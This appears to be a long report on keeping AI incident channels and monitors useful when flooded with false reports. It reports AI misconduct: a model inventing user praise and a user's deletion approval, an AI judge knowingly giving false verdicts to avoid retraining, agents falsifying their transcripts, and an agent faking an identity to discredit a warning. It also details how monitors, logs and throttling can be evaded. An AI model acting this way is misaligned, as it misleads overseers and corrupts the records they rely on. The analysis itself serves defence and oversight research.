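Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, gives one of the few published error rates for a model's reports about its own work. An automated classifier checked whether the model's final account of a training task contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared with older models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of attempts, compared with 0.59% and 0.46% for the two oldest models in the comparison. The true rates are probably higher because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases. Behaviour in training may also differ from behaviour in use.

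Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the model, and found two incidents in which the model made up statements from users. In one, the model was counting consecutive alerts to which no human had responded. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anyone relying on the counter would have thought that a person was paying attention to the alerts. In the other incident, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it made up a quotation in which the user gave permission.

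Both incidents made a situation look safer than it was, the opposite of a false alarm. Anthropic placed the counter incident in a group of erratic behaviours seen in fewer than 0.001% of the outputs it monitored, and the invented approval in a group seen in fewer than 0.01%. Its monitoring found no overtly malicious acts and no long-term strategic deception. But a model can corrupt a record without a strategy, because an invented approval misleads an investigator just as much if the model produced it to finish a task.

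### The search for a deliberate false alarm

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against what their users intended. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs. METR does not sort the incidents by whether an agent raised a false alarm, and it cautions that companies may have missed or withheld more serious cases. Its sources do not appear to include the later Hugging Face break-in, in which agents faked their logs, so its finding about logs may not cover that incident.

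The closest real case seems to come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's account of tests in July 2026, when an agent invented a second identity to vouch for its work after a real person had publicly warned about it. According to KRDO, a Colorado news station, the institute said it had never seen an AI system deceive a real person so severely without prompting. The agent was trying to discredit a true warning, which has much the same purpose as flooding a reporting channel with false ones. But its aim was to get its work accepted, and it did not raise a false alarm or target its own monitor. The testers had also switched off some of the developer's safeguards, and the agent's attempts failed.

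Simulations provide some evidence that a model acting as a monitor may knowingly give a false verdict. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the agent had complied. The right answer was always no. Some judges were told that developers would use a "non-compliant" verdict to train such refusals out of future models. When told this, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong verdict in 85.6% of 90 trials. In some cases, the model acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning, then gave the false verdict because the true one would lead to that training.

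A stricter definition of compliance reduced this to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a verdict. Four models from other companies gave wrong verdicts in 1% to 14% of trials under the original definition. But that comparison is unfair to the Claude models, because the researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

All the wrong verdicts cleared an agent that the judge should have flagged. Every transcript contained a real refusal, so the experiment could not produce a false alarm. A model with the opposite goal might well flag innocent agents, but nobody has yet shown this.

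### A monitor in use at OpenAI

OpenAI runs a monitor on agents that use its Astra models. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for software developers, the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop the conversation if it detects a possible problem.

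A flag means someone should review what the agent did, but it does not prove that the agent disobeyed its instructions or that the user broke a rule. OpenAI warns that the monitor can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems. The monitor works separately from the agent, so a deletion may be complete before the flag appears, and stopping the conversation does not undo the deletion.

Coverage depends on how a customer's software connects to the model. OpenAI does not apply this monitor to its Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still run there. On its Responses interface, OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer uses one of three features that let it recognise when a request continues an earlier conversation. The developer guide states that OpenAI also monitors the other requests on that interface and can send alerts about them. But OpenAI's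 help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists only requests that use one of the three features as monitored. A customer who relied on only one of these pages could misunderstand what the monitor covers.

This design gives a model little opportunity to raise untraceable alarms. Each alert has an identifier that customers can use to find the request and response it refers to. Finding out why the monitor raised the alert may be harder. OpenAI describes the stated reason as a category, not a full investigation report, and sometimes no reason is given. Customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data get no detailed explanation. OpenAI also cautions that the alerts are not a complete audit history, so customers need to keep their own records.

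The user or the customer's staff do most of the reviewing. They know what they asked for, which helps them recognise a harmless case such as the hospital's scheduled backup. But they may lack the time or skill to read an agent's actions closely. Each customer also sees only its own alerts, so only OpenAI could see the pattern if a model caused a few false alarms at each of a thousand companies.

False alarms also have an immediate downside for these users, because customers on the developer interfaces cannot resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. In ChatGPT, users can sometimes let a paused conversation continue after reviewing the findings. Someone who had seen many pointless pauses might start continuing without reading the findings. Neither guide gives a false positive rate or reports how often users continue, so readers cannot tell whether this has happened.

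### Judging intent from a transcript

Calling a false report fabricated requires evidence of what its maker knew. Investigators can question a person and look for a motive, but with an AI model their main evidence is often the transcript, the record of what it read, wrote and did. That record may not show why the model made a false report. In the alert counter case, the model may have produced the praise by mistake, much as chatbots invented functions in curl's code. It may have been trying to finish a tedious job or, less plausibly, it may have wanted the alerts to look answered. Its visible actions would have been the same in each case.

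The meaning of a transcript also depends on which model produced it. If a weak model misreads a backup as data theft, it probably made an honest mistake. The same misreading is more suspicious from a model that has judged hundreds of similar backups correctly. A reviewer who sees only one transcript cannot make that comparison.

A model's written reasoning can help, especially if the model states a motive outright. But Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what led to the behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its reasoning more reliably than almost all of Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore weaker evidence than an open admission.

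Another problem with tests is that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. This is too few runs to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

Repeated trials are more informative because investigators can change only what a false report would achieve and see whether the model makes more false reports. In the experiment with AI judges, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong verdicts fell from 85.6% to 16.7% when the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" verdict would be the one used against similar behaviour. Random mistakes would not have changed with the consequence like that. When the researchers mentioned no consequence, the rate was 27.8%, which suggests that some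 wrong verdicts had other causes, such as a loose reading of the question.

This method needs dozens of runs and access to the same model in the same setting, which a customer with one puzzling alert will seldom have. It can also show only a model's general tendency, not the reason for a particular report. If investigators use an AI model to read the transcripts, that model may be biased too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model had written them.

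Reviewers can act without determining whether a model intended to deceive them. They can check its reports against records it could not edit, and they can restrict the model if it makes many false reports.

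## How can a channel deter junk without losing genuine reporters?

A channel can reduce the number of false reports it receives by making reports less profitable, more expensive or harder to send. The same measures can put off honest people, some of whom may be the only ones who know about a failure.

### When a filter is worth its losses

Suppose an office receives 400 reports a month, of which 20 are genuine. It adopts a filter that stops 90% of the junk and 20% of the genuine reports, then checks as many of the rest as it can, in random order.

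| | Without the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine reports received | 20 | 16 |
| Junk reports received | 380 | 38 |
| Precision | 5% | 30% |
| Genuine cases found if the office can check 100 | 5 | 16 |
| Genuine cases found if the office can check 400 | 20 | 16 |

With the filter, an office that can check only 100 reports finds more than three times as many genuine cases, but an office that can check all 400 misses four. The break-even point is 320 reports. An office that can check that many without the filter covers 80% of its reports and finds 80% of the genuine cases, the same share that the filter lets through.

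This assumes that all genuine reports are equally important. If the four lost reports mattered as much as the other 16 together, the filter would be worthwhile only for an office that could check less than half its reports. The filter may also stop the same kind of warning every time. Without the filter, an office that checks 100 reports has a one-in-four chance of reaching any given warning, so it would probably hear about a recurring problem eventually. If the filter always stops the only people who can see that problem from reporting it, the office will never hear about it.

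A filter can be worse than no filter if someone sending false reports knows how to pass it. If all 380 false reports got through, the office would receive 396 reports, check 100 and find about four genuine cases, compared with five without the filter.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a related trade-off mathematically. Skilled researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws in a company's software. Stricter reporting rules drive away some researchers but no attackers, since attackers don't file reports. The company spends less on checking reports but loses more to break-ins. In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of skilled researchers from about 26 to 9, and the company gains only if checking reports is expensive enough. When a break-in does three times as much damage, checking has to be nearly twice as expensive before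 the company gains.

The model contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of such rules and is more useful for understanding their drawbacks. Oyama and colleagues also derive a test that a company could apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if its savings exceed the cost of a break-in multiplied by the drop in valid reports of severe flaws. If a break-in costs $1 million and the company receives one fewer such report, the rule passes the test only if it saves more than $1 million. A smaller saving doesn't prove that the rule did harm, because attackers may never find the unreported flaw.

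Precision is a poor test of a filter, since in the example it rises from 5% to 30% even for the office that loses four genuine cases. Oyama and colleagues warn of a similar problem on bounty platforms. After some researchers leave, those who remain each find more flaws, so the rules appear to be working.

### Removing rewards

curl's bounty offered from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, which covers a talk by Stenberg. Stenberg thought the money explained why senders labelled every report critical. But Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, had also foreseen two problems with ending the bounty. Many senders seemed to believe that they were helping, so they might continue without payment, and some highly skilled researchers would lose interest.

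The results at curl are hard to interpret because the project changed platforms at the same time. Reports improved from March, but when asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg (bagder, 2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of Linux and other projects noticed the same improvement that spring, which curl's decision about its own bounty cannot explain.

Ending the bounty may still have helped. Decred, a cryptocurrency project, announced in May that it was closing its bounty because reports were becoming longer, more numerous and worse (*Bounty Program Hiatus*, 2026). ZCG (2026), a committee that funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, also complained of growing numbers of speculative and duplicate reports while it was still paying for reports. Rewards may therefore have kept attracting junk to some projects after the tools improved. But a project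 without a bounty can have the same trouble. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that reports to their project, which had never offered a reward, had risen by 600%.

Losing skilled researchers is a real risk. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when Google raised its rewards in July 2024, increasing the maximum for the most sensitive targets from $31,337 to $101,010. The number of vulnerabilities that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally well reported rose from about 1.5 a month to 4.7. The number of new researchers hardly changed, but the newcomers included a small group who found far more than earlier newcomers had.

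This suggests that money matters most to the most productive reporters, so a programme that stops paying may lose them even if it keeps its occasional reporters. The study is not a direct test of this, because Google raised its rewards rather than removing them. Wang and colleagues also counted only confirmed vulnerabilities, so their results do not show whether higher rewards attracted more junk. The study covers a period before the flood of AI-generated reports.

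A programme can also keep its larger rewards and remove only the smallest. GitHub's *Raising the bar* announced that reports without significant security impact would earn branded merchandise instead of cash, even if they led to a fix. An incident portal that pays nothing, such as California's, cannot deter junk by cutting rewards.

### Fees and deposits

A channel can charge senders a fee for each report, or take a deposit that it returns under certain conditions. Cohen argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that people now send reports that are probably wrong because they lose almost nothing by guessing. Cohen suggests a deposit of about $100, refunded to anyone who made an earnest attempt.

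curl's figures show how this could work. Its average payment was about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability. If a wrong report lost the sender $100, a report would be worth sending only if it had more than about an 8% chance of being right. The average report in 2025 had a chance below 5%, so sending it would have lost money on average. A report with the earlier 15% chance would still have been worthwhile. But this assumes that people know their chances, and someone who trusts a chatbot's invented flaw may pay without hesitation.

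Stenberg expected a fee to slow the junk significantly but thought it would be "rather hostile" for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting fees, and Stenberg did not want to manage money.

Some programmes do charge, mostly in the cryptocurrency industry. The table draws on Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements* and Ethereum's bug report form. Cantina and HackenProof are bounty platforms, and only some of their programmes charge.

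| Recipient | Correct report | Honest mistake | Spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cantina | Refund | Refund | No refund |
| HackenProof bug bounties | Refund | No refund | No refund |
| Ethereum | No refund | No refund | No refund |

Cantina's policy is the most lenient towards honest reporters, but it depends on someone deciding who was honest. Cantina also keeps the deposit if a sender exaggerates how serious a flaw is, which people can do in good faith. HackenProof refunds the deposit if someone else reported the flaw first, but otherwise counts a report as valid only if it earned a bounty. Ethereum requires a small "burn", a payment that destroys the cryptocurrency. Nobody profits from a burn, so the recipient has no financial reason to reject good reports. Cohen concedes that ordinary deposits could attract swindlers, who would set up fake bounty programmes and keep the money.

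None of the three has published figures on reports before and after it began charging. Ethereum has a notice on its form that replies may be slow because of a large increase in reports, but does not specify whether the increase came before the fee.

Requiring reporters to pay would suit an AI incident channel badly. It would exclude people without spare money or a convenient way to pay, and a card payment can reveal who an employee is. It may also do little to stop a deliberate flood. At $100 per report, it would cost $10,000 to file the 100 false reports that would overwhelm the small office described earlier, a tiny fraction of what the broadband industry spent on its net neutrality comments.

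### Reputation scores and limits

HackerOne lowers a researcher's score when a recipient rejects a report. Stenberg found this a mild threat to established users and almost none to newcomers, who could open another account the next week. A score therefore gives little protection unless the channel also restricts people who have no score.

Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, received more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than its security team could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum of 1.0 for Signal, HackerOne's measure of how good someone's past reports were. At first newcomers could still send a limited number of reports, but on February 19 the project blocked them from reporting through HackerOne too. They can still contact the team through a workplace chat service.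 Node.js gives no figures on how many reports arrived afterwards or how many newcomers used the chat service.

A reputation requirement suits people who report flaws regularly, but an employee who sees one AI system deceive its developer may send only one report in a lifetime. A patient adversary could earn a good score with real but trivial findings and use it later to support a false report.

Limits on the number of reports do less harm to honest people, because few of them have many urgent warnings at once. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, restricts how many unresolved reports a sender with a poor record can have at a time. Oyama and colleagues describe how Immunefi, also a bounty platform, allows new researchers one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a payment. A limit of one tip per person a day would have cut the roughly 12,000 tips that two people sent the SEC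 in fiscal 2025 to at most 730.

Such limits work only if each person has one account. Someone with a hundred accounts could send Immunefi a hundred reports a day. Bugcrowd found senders using several accounts to get around its rules, and now checks the identity of anyone who wants to report to its managed bounty programmes. It also found people who seemed to be using its verdicts to train AI systems. Detailed rejections help honest reporters improve, but they can also teach others to make more convincing fakes.

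### Required reproducers

GitHub will no longer treat a report as complete unless it includes a working demonstration of the flaw and the harm it can do. It lets reporters use AI tools if they check the output before submitting it. Ethereum discards reports that have no working demonstration.

Requiring reporters to include a script that reproduces the fault used to deter junk more than it does now. Stenberg wrote in the autumn of 2026 that producing such a script now took "just a prompt or two". The scripts are still useful as evidence, because a script either triggers the fault or doesn't. But they don't show whether the fault matters, and few of the faults that Anthropic reported to curl were vulnerabilities.

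Even an expert may be unable to supply the proof a channel requires. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that had become public. The people who handled its reports wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys, which GitGuardian could have provided only by carrying out an attack, according to Oyama and colleagues. The handlers closed the reports without payment.

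AI incidents are often harder to reproduce than software faults, because a model may behave differently each time and the developer may have replaced it since. The hospital technician from the earlier example could not make the agent steal the passwords again, and should not try. A more suitable rule would require details that a witness is likely to have, such as the time, the account and what they saw. A reviewer could compare these with the developer's logs, although a fabricator could invent them too.

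### Declarations, bans and public shaming

In May 2025 curl began asking reporters whether they had used AI. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Stenberg promised searching follow-up questions for anyone who said yes and an instant ban for anyone who sent AI slop. According to Brockmeier, people answered honestly in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Reporters could avoid the extra questions by lying, usually without consequence. The question would be of little use now, since every recent report to curl has involved AI.

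The bans also failed, because people could return under a new name the next day. Stenberg then published bad reports to shame their senders, which helped somewhat but did not stop the bad reports. Shaming works best on people who use their real names and care about their reputation. On an incident channel, it could also frighten away witnesses who are unsure of what they saw.

Bans work better when a new account is hard to get. Bugcrowd permanently bans people for "submission farming", which means sending many careless reports in the hope that a few will pay, and requires anyone who appeals to prove their identity. One Bugcrowd post lists a ban as the penalty for ten invalid reports, but its *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* describes a 30-day suspension after ten in a row. Bugcrowd has not published how many honest people these rules penalized.

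Suspecting reporters of being AI can also alienate people who have something to report. In the discussion below ZCG's announcement, someone who said that maintainers had accepted several of their findings asked who would decide on payment. A committee member replied "with absolute certainty" that they were dealing with an AI bot, which another participant called ridiculous. The discussion does not establish whether the committee member was right, but the question was reasonable either way.

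### Penalties for false claims

The SEC can permanently bar someone from its whistleblower programme after three award claims that it finds frivolous or without a plausible link between the person's tip and the case. The SEC reports that in fiscal 2025 it barred five people and denied awards to 275. The bar affects few of the people whose claims fail, and someone who makes one bad claim is in effect warned before losing the right to an award.

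This rule does not stop a flood of tips, because it counts frivolous award claims, which are submitted separately from tips. A person could send the SEC thousands of tips without triggering the rule by never claiming an award. Losing future awards also would not deter someone who only wants to waste the agency's time.

A penalty for false tips or incident reports would have to apply to the reports themselves and, to be fair, require proof that the sender knew the report was false. That is difficult to prove even when the sender is known, and a sender who is anonymous or abroad may be out of reach. The rule would exempt honest mistakes, but an employee who already fears the company may not trust officials to recognise one. Such a penalty probably works best against people who send many false reports, because repetition helps prove intent.

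### Temporary closure

A channel can also stop accepting reports for a while. This gives reviewers a rest, as curl's closure did in July 2026, but it turns away good reports as well as bad ones. Stenberg (2026) expected some reports to pile up until August, with more duplicates than usual because several people would have found the same flaw. Other security teams that Stenberg belonged to had stayed open, and most of their reports kept coming. The closure therefore probably only postponed part of curl's work.

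Decred closed its bounty without setting a reopening date and said it would resume only once it had protection against spam. Closing gives a project time to repair its channel, but a small team may take months to do so.

Closing a reporting channel is much riskier for AI incidents than for software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in curl can wait a month to report it, possibly without any harm occurring, but an agent that has copied a hospital's passwords may already be causing harm. A state office also could not close entirely, because developers must report incidents to it by legal deadlines. If it closed only its public form, it would need another route for emergencies, and junk would probably move there unless that route had its own checks.

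### Reporters who cannot give their names

Most of these measures disadvantage a frightened employee, who may have no reputation score, be unable to copy the model or its logs, and refuse to give a name because only a few people at the company know about the problem. Someone inventing a story could look the same. Rejecting every such report would stop many fabrications, but also some of the most valuable warnings.

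One solution is to give unknown reporters a separate route. Bugcrowd requires identity checks only for managed bounty programmes, so people who have not proved who they are can still use its vulnerability disclosure programmes. An incident office could likewise accept anonymous reports but check reports from known reporters first.

The office in the example can check 100 reports a month and receives 54 through the filter, so it has 46 checks to spare. If it set aside the other 346 reports instead of refusing them, it could check about 13% of them at random. On average, it would find one more genuine case every two months. An employee's warning that failed the filter would have a small chance of being checked, though less than the 25% chance it had without the filter. An office that charges a fee can't do this, because people who won't pay never send their reports.

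Trusted intermediaries can give anonymous reporters a better chance of being believed. A lawyer, union or nonprofit could meet the employee, look at their evidence and pass on the warning without the name. The office would then be judging the intermediary's record, so someone who reports only once could benefit from years of careful work by others. But intermediaries have limited time and knowledge. Cohen says bounty platforms filter reports fairly well but have to forward those beyond their expertise. An intermediary that accepts every report becomes another channel flooded with junk, and one that a fabricator deceives may lose its reputation.

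Confidential identity checks are a compromise between anonymous and named reporting. A body separate from the reviewers could confirm that someone works for an AI company, then give the reviewers a code in place of the name. The reviewers could send questions through that body and see when 50 reports came from one person. A confirmed employee could still lie. The checking body would also hold a list of whistleblowers that a court might demand or an intruder might steal, and details in a report could reveal who wrote it even without a name.

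In aviation's confidential reporting system, NASA removes reporters' names and cannot punish them, which suggests that similar protections would make people more willing to take the risk of reporting. Cal OES can share reports with other agencies, so an AI company's employee would have to trust Cal OES and those agencies, or trust an intermediary to withhold their name from all of them.

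## How can reviewers find the genuine alerts during a flood?

Fees, bans and reputation scores only affect people who send reports. They don't stop a monitor from raising alerts, so reviewers also need ways to sort what has already arrived. In the earlier example, 9 genuine alerts came in among 1,000 ordinary false ones and 4,000 fabricated ones, and a team that reviewed 500 at random would find only about 0.9 genuine alerts on average. Suppose one of the nine concerns the hospital's agent, which copied a password file to an outside server and deleted the log entry.

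Reviewers can pick out genuine alerts better than chance if they confirm where each alert came from, group it with related alerts, rank it, test its claim and record the result.

### Confirming the origin

A reviewer who opens the hospital alert first checks that the session exists, that it ran on the hospital's account, and that the recorded steps match the alert. The same check works on reports from outsiders. If someone describes an attack by a particular account at a particular time and the developer has no record of such a session, the report is probably false or has the wrong details. The check cannot refute the 4,000 fabricated alerts, because someone really ran those sessions, but it shows which accounts ran them and when, which helps reviewers group the alerts.

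An origin check is only as reliable as the log it uses. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to falsify their own transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them for signs of cheating. METR found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A reviewer who had only those transcripts could have reached the wrong conclusion about an alert even after checking it carefully.

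Operators can make this harder by having a system outside the agent's reach write the log. For instance, the server that receives a file can record the transfer, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account. Operators can also make a log tamper-evident, so that any change leaves a trace. In a common design, each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing or deleting an entry breaks its link to the next one. An intruder could repair the chain by recalculating all the later hashes, but the last hash would then differ from any copy the operator had stored elsewhere. With such a log, the hospital's reviewer could tell that an entry was missing and roughly where it had been, but not what it had contained.

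Hashes protect an entry only once it is in the log. If an agent tricks the system into recording something false, the hashes will still match. Keeping several logs on different systems helps, because a forger has to make them all agree. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarizes the report's findings, agents at that time could not coherently falsify many log systems without making errors. Models have improved since, and the July agents falsified some records, so developers should not rely on this limitation.

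### Grouping and throttling

Whoever made 4,000 fabricated alerts probably reused many of the same stories. Suppose software can use the accounts, timing and sequence of actions to sort these alerts into 40 groups of about 100, and no genuine alert resembles any of the groups. The team checks one alert from each group, finds it false and closes the group. That takes 40 reviews and leaves 460 for the other 1,009 alerts, so the team finds 9 × 460 / 1,009, or about 4.1, of the 9 genuine cases, compared with 4.5 on an ordinary day.

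When reviewers group alerts, the damage depends on how many different stories the sender can produce. If the same 4,000 alerts fell into 400 groups of ten, checking one per group would leave the team only 100 more reviews. It would find about 0.9 genuine cases, no more than it would by picking alerts at random.

Grouping can also start inside the detector, before anyone sees the alerts. Tedesco and Aickelin tested a throttling method called a token bucket on their recorded flood. The bucket gains tokens at a fixed rate, up to a limit, and each alert must use one to get through. A short burst passes, but a sustained flood soon runs out of tokens. With one token a second and room for ten, the detector reduced 300,299 alerts to 109.

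The software can keep a record of surplus alerts by storing one alert with a count of its repeats. This shrank the log from about 472 megabytes to less than 0.2, or to about 0.75 when the software also stored the time of every repeat. A reviewer then sees a single line and can open the full run of repeats if necessary. This method works best when the alerts are identical. If an attacker varies details such as the sender's address, the software must store each difference or lose it.

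A plain throttle may also discard the one alert that matters. To avoid this, Tedesco and Aickelin combined the token bucket with an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take, what each step requires and what it makes possible. Each step has its own limit, so a flood of alerts about one step cannot use up the tokens for another. The hospital incident could be three steps on such a graph: reading the password file, copying it out and deleting the log entry. Thousands of fabricated alerts about password files might use up the tokens for the first step, but the alert about the deletion would still get through. The software would look for earlier alerts that fit the same attack, and could fill in a step if its alert was missing.

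With a limit of two alerts a second and bursts of 20, this design reduced 300,741 alerts to 696. But Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) acknowledge in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* that the recording contained no attack scenarios, so they added some plausible consequences themselves. The test shows that throttling greatly reduces alert volume, but not that a real attack in several steps would still be visible after throttling.

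Alerts that match no step on the graph are harder to handle. Tedesco and Aickelin gave each type of unmatched alert its own limit and left the question of how best to treat them to future work. AI developers would often have this problem, because a model may misbehave in a way that nobody has mapped.

### Genuine alerts inside a group

Grouping can make a genuine alert harder to find if it looks like the fabricated ones, and someone who wants to hide a particular incident would try to create that resemblance. Suppose three of the nine genuine alerts each fall into a different one of the 40 groups. Each of those three groups then has about 101 members, so a reviewer who checks one member at random has about a 1% chance of picking the genuine alert.

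| How the fabricated alerts are grouped | Genuine cases found in 500 reviews |
| --- | --- |
| No grouping | 0.9 |
| 40 groups, no genuine alerts inside | 4.1 |
| 40 groups, three genuine alerts inside | 2.8 |
| 40 groups, all nine genuine alerts inside | 0.1 |
| 400 groups, no genuine alerts inside | 0.9 |

If all nine were inside the groups, the team would spend its other 460 reviews on ordinary false alerts and find almost nothing.

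The best protection is to close a group of alerts for a reason that applies to every member, rather than because the members look alike. If the reviewer finds that the first alert came from a scheduled backup, software can compare the other hundred with the customers' backup schedules. The hospital's transfer would not match, so it would go back into the queue. Some reasons are too complicated to check automatically, and groups closed for those reasons deserve more caution.

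Reviewers should also choose at random which alert to check. If they always checked the first to arrive or the one with the highest score, someone who knew this could make sure that alert always came from a harmless session.

Reviewers must still check some random alerts in closed groups, although on a single day these checks usually find fewer genuine alerts than the same number of reviews would find elsewhere. If the team with three hidden cases spent 100 reviews on random alerts from the groups, each grouped alert would have about a 2.5% chance of selection. On average, the team would find less than a tenth of a hidden case and miss about 0.6 of a case elsewhere. The checks help when a problem recurs. If one genuine alert of the same kind landed in a group every day for four weeks, checking a single member of each group would give the team about a 24% chance of finding at least one. The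 extra checks would raise that chance to about 63%. Fewer extra checks would leave more reviews for other alerts, but the team would take longer to uncover the problem.

Finding no genuine alerts in these checks is only mildly reassuring. If all 100 checked alerts are false, up to about 3% of the grouped alerts could still plausibly be genuine. In a flood of 4,000, that would be 120 alerts, many more than the nine that reviewers are looking for.

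### Ranking by harm and testing the claim

The team could rank alerts by how much harm would follow if they were true, whether that harm is still going on, and whether anything outside the monitor supports them. The hospital alert would rank high because someone may already be using the passwords. The monitor's score is a poor way to rank alerts in this flood because the fabricated sessions are designed to score highly.

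A reviewer tests an alert's claim by looking for evidence that would exist only if the claim were true. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, which is a good reason not to depend on only one.

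Suppose customers' network records contain an unexplained outgoing transfer in 90% of genuine cases and 1% of the others. If software checked all 5,009 alerts against those records and kept only the matches, about 8 genuine alerts and 50 false ones would remain. The team could easily read all 58, and would find about 8 genuine cases instead of 0.9. This assumes that the person behind the flood did not know about the check. If every fabricated session included a real transfer to an outside server, about 4,018 alerts would remain and the team would find one genuine case.

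The two kinds of evidence must also be independent, meaning that one mistake or forgery could not produce both. Two monitors that read the same agent log may agree only because the log is wrong. The hospital's network records are more useful because the agent had no access to them.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output, give developers another kind of evidence that an agent does not write down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team wants monitors that inspect activations directly. As models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, so monitors that only read text could catch less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems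 without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Activations could also help reviewers judge intent. Lindsey points out that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If a model made a false report, its activations might show whether it had confused a backup with a theft or had been trying to mislead.

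Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes one such method and corroborates its audit findings by independent methods. This corroboration is important because the translations can contain false claims and vary with the part of the model that the tool examines, as the critical review *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes. The review adds that if developers rewarded models for harmless-looking translations, models might learn to produce activity that the tool translates as harmless, and the translations would lose much of their value as evidence.

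Such a reading is therefore a good reason to review an alert sooner during a flood, but not to close one unread. Only people with access to the model's internals can obtain a reading. The hospital could not, and Cal OES could only if the developer shared it.

### Recording what the reviewer found

A record of each verdict lets others correct mistakes. Since the curl project began handling minor flaws in public, its maintainers have labeled every issue that may affect security. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the label means the issue is awaiting assessment, until the team decides whether it is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Anyone can comment, and the team will reassess an issue if someone objects convincingly. An AI incident office could seldom publish its reports like this, but it could let the sender or a second reviewer challenge a verdict.

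The record should distinguish false alerts from those that nobody had time to check. In the example, the team leaves hundreds of alerts unread even after it has grouped the fabricated ones. If it counted these unread alerts as false, its statistics would be wrong, and any AI tool that learned from the record would learn to dismiss similar alerts. It also helps if reviewers briefly note why they rejected an alert, because software can apply the reason to the rest of its group.

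### How well AI can do the triage

AI tools can read every alert in a flood, which people cannot, but they may discard some genuine ones. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could predict whether bug reports were valid, using 9,942 published reports from HackerOne, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542. The first three rows of the table cover all types of flaw, and the last two cover only flaws that disclose information.

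| Model | Accuracy | Invalid reports caught | Valid reports rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 28% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 44% | 15% |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on these reports | 88% | 43% | 4% |
| GPT-5, disclosed information only | 78% | 29% | 13% |
| The same, with examples of past decisions | 89% | 86% | 11% |

GPT-5 was right about 82% of the reports, while accepting every report would have been right about 86% of the time. The models mostly erred by accepting reports that only looked like real flaws. GPT-5 improved greatly when the researchers gave it similar past reports and the reasons reviewers had rejected the invalid ones. Giving it a list of the systems that each programme covered did not help.

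The incident office from the earlier example receives 400 reports a month, of which 20 are genuine, and can check 100. Without a filter, it finds five genuine cases. If GPT-5 screened the reports with the error rates in the first row, about 294 would remain and the office would find about six genuine cases. With the error rates in the last row, about 73 would remain, so the office could check them all and would find about 18.

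This estimate is optimistic because the 86% comes from one type of flaw and from reports that people had chosen to publish, most of them valid. An adversary could also rewrite a fabricated report until a similar model accepted it. But the models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-5 and may do much better. Zheng and colleagues measured how well a model can judge a report by reading it, but a current agent can often run the reproducer too.

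#### Persuasive reports that are wrong

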